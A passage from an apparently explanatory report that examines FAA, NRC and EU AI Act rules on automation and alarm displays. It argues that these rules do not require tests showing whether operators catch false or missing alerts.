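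This comes closest of the four to a valid test, but a manufacturer could satisfy it without showing users a single false alert. A complete shutdown is a failure mode, and users will notice it far more easily than a plausible but wrong message. The stated purpose of the realistic tests is to ensure that performance doesn't suffer and workload doesn't rise, not to show that users catch errors.

Some of the chapter's design advice only partly matches the evidence on displays. The chapter recommends showing important events in the same place each time and, when workload is high, using spatial displays instead of text where possible. It cites one 1981 source for the advice on spatial displays and does not warn that a cue pointing to the wrong place may be hard to reject.

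A later edition of the *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) can be tailored to each project. In 2021, Cardosi and colleagues drafted a replacement for its automation chapter and left the material on operational testing and alarms for other documents. If the FAA adopts the draft, designers will have to look elsewhere for the testing requirements.

### Nuclear control rooms

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the interfaces of nuclear plants using its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700). The 2020 edition covers features such as alarm limits, filtering, layout and message wording. Its criteria are not requirements, and reviewers can accept a design that departs from them. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), which sets out how the agency judges applications, an applicant whose design differs from the plan's criteria has to explain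 why the alternative is acceptable.

The 2020 guidelines also draw on NRC research into how operators detect failing digital instruments, which can cause wrong alarms. The latest edition, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), adds a section on combining displays, controls and other resources to help crews work reliably. It does not list the sections on alarms and automation as updated.

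Integrated system validation, a different stage of the review, uses measured performance. In a paper published by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), John O'Hara describes it as testing whether the equipment, software and staff together meet performance requirements and support safe operation. The NRC's criteria for this stage are in another document, NUREG-0711.

This result is measured, but it covers the plant as a whole, so a crew could pass with a poor alarm display if it relied on other instruments, much as the Halden crews handled every fault whichever display they had. To learn whether the alarm display helps crews catch errors, testers would have to include false and missing alarms and score the crews' responses to them separately.

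### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

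Making operators aware that a system can be wrong is a weak safeguard, because Vicente and Matute's students followed wrong labels even when they knew roughly how often the AI made mistakes. Article 14 sets no acceptable rate of missed errors and does not itself require a test with wrong outputs, so a supplier could provide an override button and a warning about automation bias without learning whether anyone uses the button when the system is wrong.

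The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.
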